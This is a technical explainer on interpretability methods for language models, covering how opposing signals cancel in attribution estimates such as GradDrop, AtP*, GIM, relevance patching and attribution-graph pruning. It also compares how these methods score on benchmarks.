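GradDrop separates paths only if they run through different layers. If +5.0 and −4.9 reach the output through two neurons in the same layer, blocking that layer removes both, and they still cancel when any other layer is blocked. GradDrop also can't reopen a path that a closed ReLU has blocked. Kramár and colleagues argue that such failures are possible but unlikely in practice. In their experiments, GradDrop either reduced the number of false negatives or left it unchanged.

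### How often this happens

The direct evidence comes from Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, on the Barcelona prompt. Kramár and colleagues took the worst false negatives among the neurons that GradDrop had corrected and divided the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect. This ratio would be 50 in the example above. Two of the neurons had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. For the neuron with a ratio of 12.2, indirect effects must have offset more than nine tenths of the direct effect.

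A third neuron had a ratio of 0 because it had no direct effect. If signals cancelled there, they did so between indirect paths, which the ratio can't detect. The evidence for cancellation between direct and indirect effects therefore comes from only two neurons and one pair of prompts, which is enough to show that it happens in a real model but not how common it is.

GradDrop adds one backward pass per layer, or about half as many if the implementation reuses intermediate results. This takes little compute compared with patching billions of neurons, but in the researchers' overall measure of compute, the extra passes often outweighed the benefit.

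GradDrop also helps less when researchers average over many prompts. Two effects that nearly cancel on one prompt usually don't cancel on another, so the component gets a reasonable average score even without GradDrop. Kramár and colleagues recommend GradDrop for single pairs of prompts and omit it for averages.

Averaging effects across prompts can also cause cancellation. If a component has an effect of +2.0 on one prompt and −1.8 on another, its average effect is only 0.1, but the average size of its effects is 1.9. Kramár and colleagues found that such opposing effects are common, and they take absolute values before averaging their estimates.

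Because any estimate may miss important components, they also developed a check for missed effects. They swap random subsets of components and use the results to calculate an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect the ranking has missed. This takes far less computation than testing each component, but it assumes that the effects of separate components roughly add up.

All these tests treat activation patching as the correct answer, which is debatable. The −4.9 in the example might come from a later layer that compensates for the swap. In that case, 0.1 correctly measures the effect of changing the neuron but greatly understates what the neuron contributed before the swap. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that GradDrop may help too, since one of its estimates leaves out the compensating layer. The direct effect is easy to compute for every component,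 but it can't replace the total effect because it is zero for any component that works only through later ones.

### Cancellation inside attention

Kramár and colleagues correct a second kind of false negative, which arises in the softmax of an attention head. The head gives each position in the text a score, and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted sum of a "value" from each position. When a weight is close to 1, the softmax's gradient is tiny. If a swap lowers a weight from 0.99 to 0.01, the linear estimate of the fall is only 0.09. Their correction recalculates the softmax exactly after each swap and uses gradients only for the rest of the model. For attention components on the Barcelona prompt, this helped more than GradDrop. They call the method with both corrections AtP*.

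Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *GIM*, describe a different problem in the same place, in which opposing terms do cancel. Suppose a head has weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) and values (1, 1, 0), so its output is 1. The gradient of the output z with respect to the score aⱼ is

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ · (gⱼ(1 − sⱼ) − Σ gₖsₖ)

where sⱼ is the weight, gⱼ is the output's gradient with respect to that weight, and the sum runs over the other positions. If the head's output is also the model's output, each gⱼ equals the value at that position. For the first position this gives 0.5 · (1 · 0.5 − 1 · 0.5) = 0. Raising the first score increases its own weight and takes exactly as much from the second, which has the same value.

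This works like the OR network, where either input is enough. If the first score is removed, the softmax moves its weight to the second position and the output is still 1. Only removing both scores shifts the weight to the third position and lowers the output to 0. Activation patching therefore also gives each score a zero, as does the softmax correction in AtP*, which is designed to reproduce the result of a swap. GradDrop doesn't help either, because the cancellation happens inside one head.

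Edin and colleagues argue that both scores deserve credit. They cite an example by Judea Pearl, in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment and both are responsible, even though either shot would have been enough. They would give no credit to a component that starts to contribute only after another is removed. This standard is reasonable but differs from Kramár and colleagues', so a method that scores well on one may score badly on the other.

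To check that this happens in trained models, they removed the two largest scores in an attention head, first separately and then together. In LLaMA-3.2 1B, removing both consistently had a larger effect than the two separate removals combined. Results were similar in other models.

### A higher temperature on the way back

Their main remedy leaves the model's prediction unchanged but uses the gradient of a softmax with a higher temperature in the backward pass, which means dividing the scores by a number above 1. This spreads the weights more evenly and includes positions with different values.

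For example, scores of 5, 5 and 0 give weights of about (0.498, 0.498, 0.003), close to those above. With the same values, the gradient for the first score is 0.0017. At a temperature of 2, the weights are (0.480, 0.480, 0.039) and the gradient is 0.0095, nearly six times as large. If all three values were 1, the gradient would be zero at any temperature, which is correct because the output would be 1 whatever the weights were.

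Gradient interaction modifications (GIM) combines this with two existing changes. The first treats the scaling factor in layer normalisation as a constant, because normalisation otherwise amplifies the remaining signals when one is removed. The second divides the gradient by two wherever the model multiplies two quantities, which splits the credit for the product equally between them, as the Shapley value does.

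Edin and colleagues tested GIM on seven language models and six datasets. They replaced tokens with spaces in order of their scores. Comprehensiveness is the average fall in the output when the highest-ranked tokens are replaced first, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when the lowest-ranked tokens are replaced first, so lower is better. The table shows results for two of the models on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. AttnLRP is the version of LRP designed for transformers.

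| Method | LLaMA 1B, compreh. | LLaMA 1B, suffic. | Qwen 1.5B, compreh. | Qwen 1.5B, suffic. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| AttnLRP | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| GIM | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.31 |

GIM did best on most combinations of model and dataset, but AttnLRP beat it on several. DeepLIFT did poorly, but it was probably tested with the Rescale rule, so its results are not evidence against RevealCancel.

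In a separate test on internal components of LLaMA 1B, GIM did best in the early layers, while integrated gradients was slightly better in the middle and late ones. The test used only the softmax correction from AtP*, so it provides no evidence about GradDrop.

It is less clear how much GIM's success depends on the higher temperature. When the researchers added the changes step by step, the two existing ones already brought a large improvement on every model. The higher temperature added more on most models, but sometimes made the scores worse on Qwen 1.5B. Edin and colleagues suspect the cause is that this model's gradients are a hundred times larger than the others', but they couldn't confirm it. They also say they can't prove that the improvement comes from correcting cancellation, since a higher temperature changes the gradients in other ways too.

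### Routes instead of signs

Both remedies still combine positive and negative amounts instead of carrying them separately through the network. GradDrop sorts paths by the layers they run through, but each of its estimates is a signed sum over all the paths that remain. Raising the temperature changes the sizes of two opposing terms so that they no longer match, but the calculation still subtracts one from the other.

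Since both methods keep the signed weights, they should be less prone to the convergence that makes z-plus maps insensitive to the chosen output. But they don't show how much of a component's influence was positive and how much was negative. Split streams would provide both amounts, but Zimmermann and Loho haven't yet tested them on transformers.

### Where the methods stand in 2026

Relevance patching keeps the formula of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with an LRP-style backward pass. *RelP* (2025) compares both methods with activation patching on eight models that complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". Relevance patching matched the true effects more closely, especially for MLP outputs and the residual stream, where attribution patching is weakest.

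Relevance patching handles each neuron's nonlinearity the way the basic LRP rule does, and it treats attention weights as constants. Treating them as constants avoids the cancellation in the softmax, but it gives no credit to components that affect the output only by directing attention.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compared many methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has 12 combinations of model and task. The benchmark keeps the components a method ranks highest and replaces the others with their values from a second prompt. Its score, CPR, is how much of the model's preference for the right answer survives, where 1 means all of it, averaged over sets of kept components of different sizes. The paper adds a measure called compactness, which counts how often the reduced model still prefers the right answer and gives more weight to small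 sets.

The table shows averages on the validation data. The two for activation patching come from averaging the paper's 12 separate scores.

| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching, Nanda's direction | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Gradient times input (attribution patching) | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Relevance patching | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Activation patching, Kramár's direction | 1.15 | 0.41 |
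| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| GIM | 1.31 | 0.42 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 |

Matryoshka Attribution, the researchers' own method, learns to rank components through training. At each training step, it picks a random number of components to keep and adjusts the scores so that the model still gives the right answer. On the test data, its lead in CPR over every other method in the table was statistically significant.

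The CPR can exceed 1 because some components lower the model's preference for the right answer. Suppose three components contribute +3, +2 and −4 to that preference, for a total of 1. Keeping only the first two gives 5, five times the full model's preference. A method can therefore raise its CPR a lot by ranking opposing components last, which probably explains much of Matryoshka Attribution's lead. On compactness, which doesn't reward an exaggerated preference, Matryoshka Attribution is barely ahead of integrated gradients.

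Although activation patching measures each component's effect exactly, it did worse than three gradient-based methods, probably because it tests components one at a time. Kramár's direction misses components that have a substitute, as removal does in the OR network. Nanda's direction misses components that work only together with others, since restoring one alone has no effect. Its CPR is close to the 0.25 of a random ranking. A method that approximates activation patching more closely therefore does not always rank components better.

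In this comparison, AttnLRP leaves the softmax gradient unchanged but performs as well as GIM. The two methods also treat neurons differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of GIM's higher softmax temperature, but it provides no evidence that correcting the softmax is essential.

The results also list AtP and AtP* separately. Their scores differ by at most 0.03 on the eight tasks that have both. AtP* used 10 to 32 times as many backward passes, which is consistent with one pass per layer, so its scores probably include GradDrop. The lack of any benefit agrees with Kramár and colleagues' finding that GradDrop matters less when one averages over many prompts, as this benchmark does.

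Both rows score between 0.77 and 0.95 on each task, much better than the average of 0.46 for gradient times input, although the underlying formula is the same. One possible reason is that Kramár and colleagues rank by absolute value. A near-cancellation can flip the sign of an estimate, as the 3% error did above. A signed ranking would then put an essential component at the bottom, while a ranking by absolute value could still place it near the top. On four tasks gradient times input scored 0.25, no better than a random ranking, which is what would happen if an essential component were among the last to be added back. Arora and colleagues found that the results of the weaker gradient methods differed from theirs mainly on MLP blocks, large components for which linear estimates tend to be poor.

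### Signs in attribution graphs

Scoring the connections between components, instead of the components themselves, reveals some cancellations. In the earlier example, the neuron's direct connection to the output would score 5.0 and its connection to the later layer would score −4.998. Kramár and colleagues therefore leave GradDrop out of their recommended procedure for connections.

Researchers draw such scores as attribution graphs and keep only the strongest connections, because a complete graph has far too many to read. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) removes the connections with the smallest absolute weights and keeps the signs of the rest. Strong positive and strong negative connections therefore both remain, whereas ranking by signed weight would remove the negative ones.

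Removing the weaker connections from a graph can distort the balance between positive and negative signals. Suppose a component receives −2 through one connection and +0.1 through each of 20 others, for a total of 0. If a researcher keeps the largest connections until they cover half of the total absolute weight, only the −2 remains, and the graph shows a strong negative influence where the net influence was zero. *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds graphs for image-generating models, acknowledges that removing connections changes the sum of the attributions and tracks the size of this error.

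Other methods rank connections by their influence along whole paths. *SCAN* (2026) adds up the products of the weights along paths of every length. If the weights keep their signs, positive and negative paths cancel again in this sum. A component that reaches the output by two paths, with products of 5.0 and −4.9, has a total influence of 0.1 and may disappear from the graph. Using absolute values raises its influence to 9.9 and keeps it in the graph, but would also keep a component whose paths cancel completely.

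The pruning threshold also affects which connections remain. *CIRCUS* (2026) prunes the same graph at many thresholds and records how often each connection survives. A connection that survives every time doesn't depend on one arbitrary threshold. But changing the threshold won't correct influence scores that already contain a cancellation, so the component still needs a direct test.
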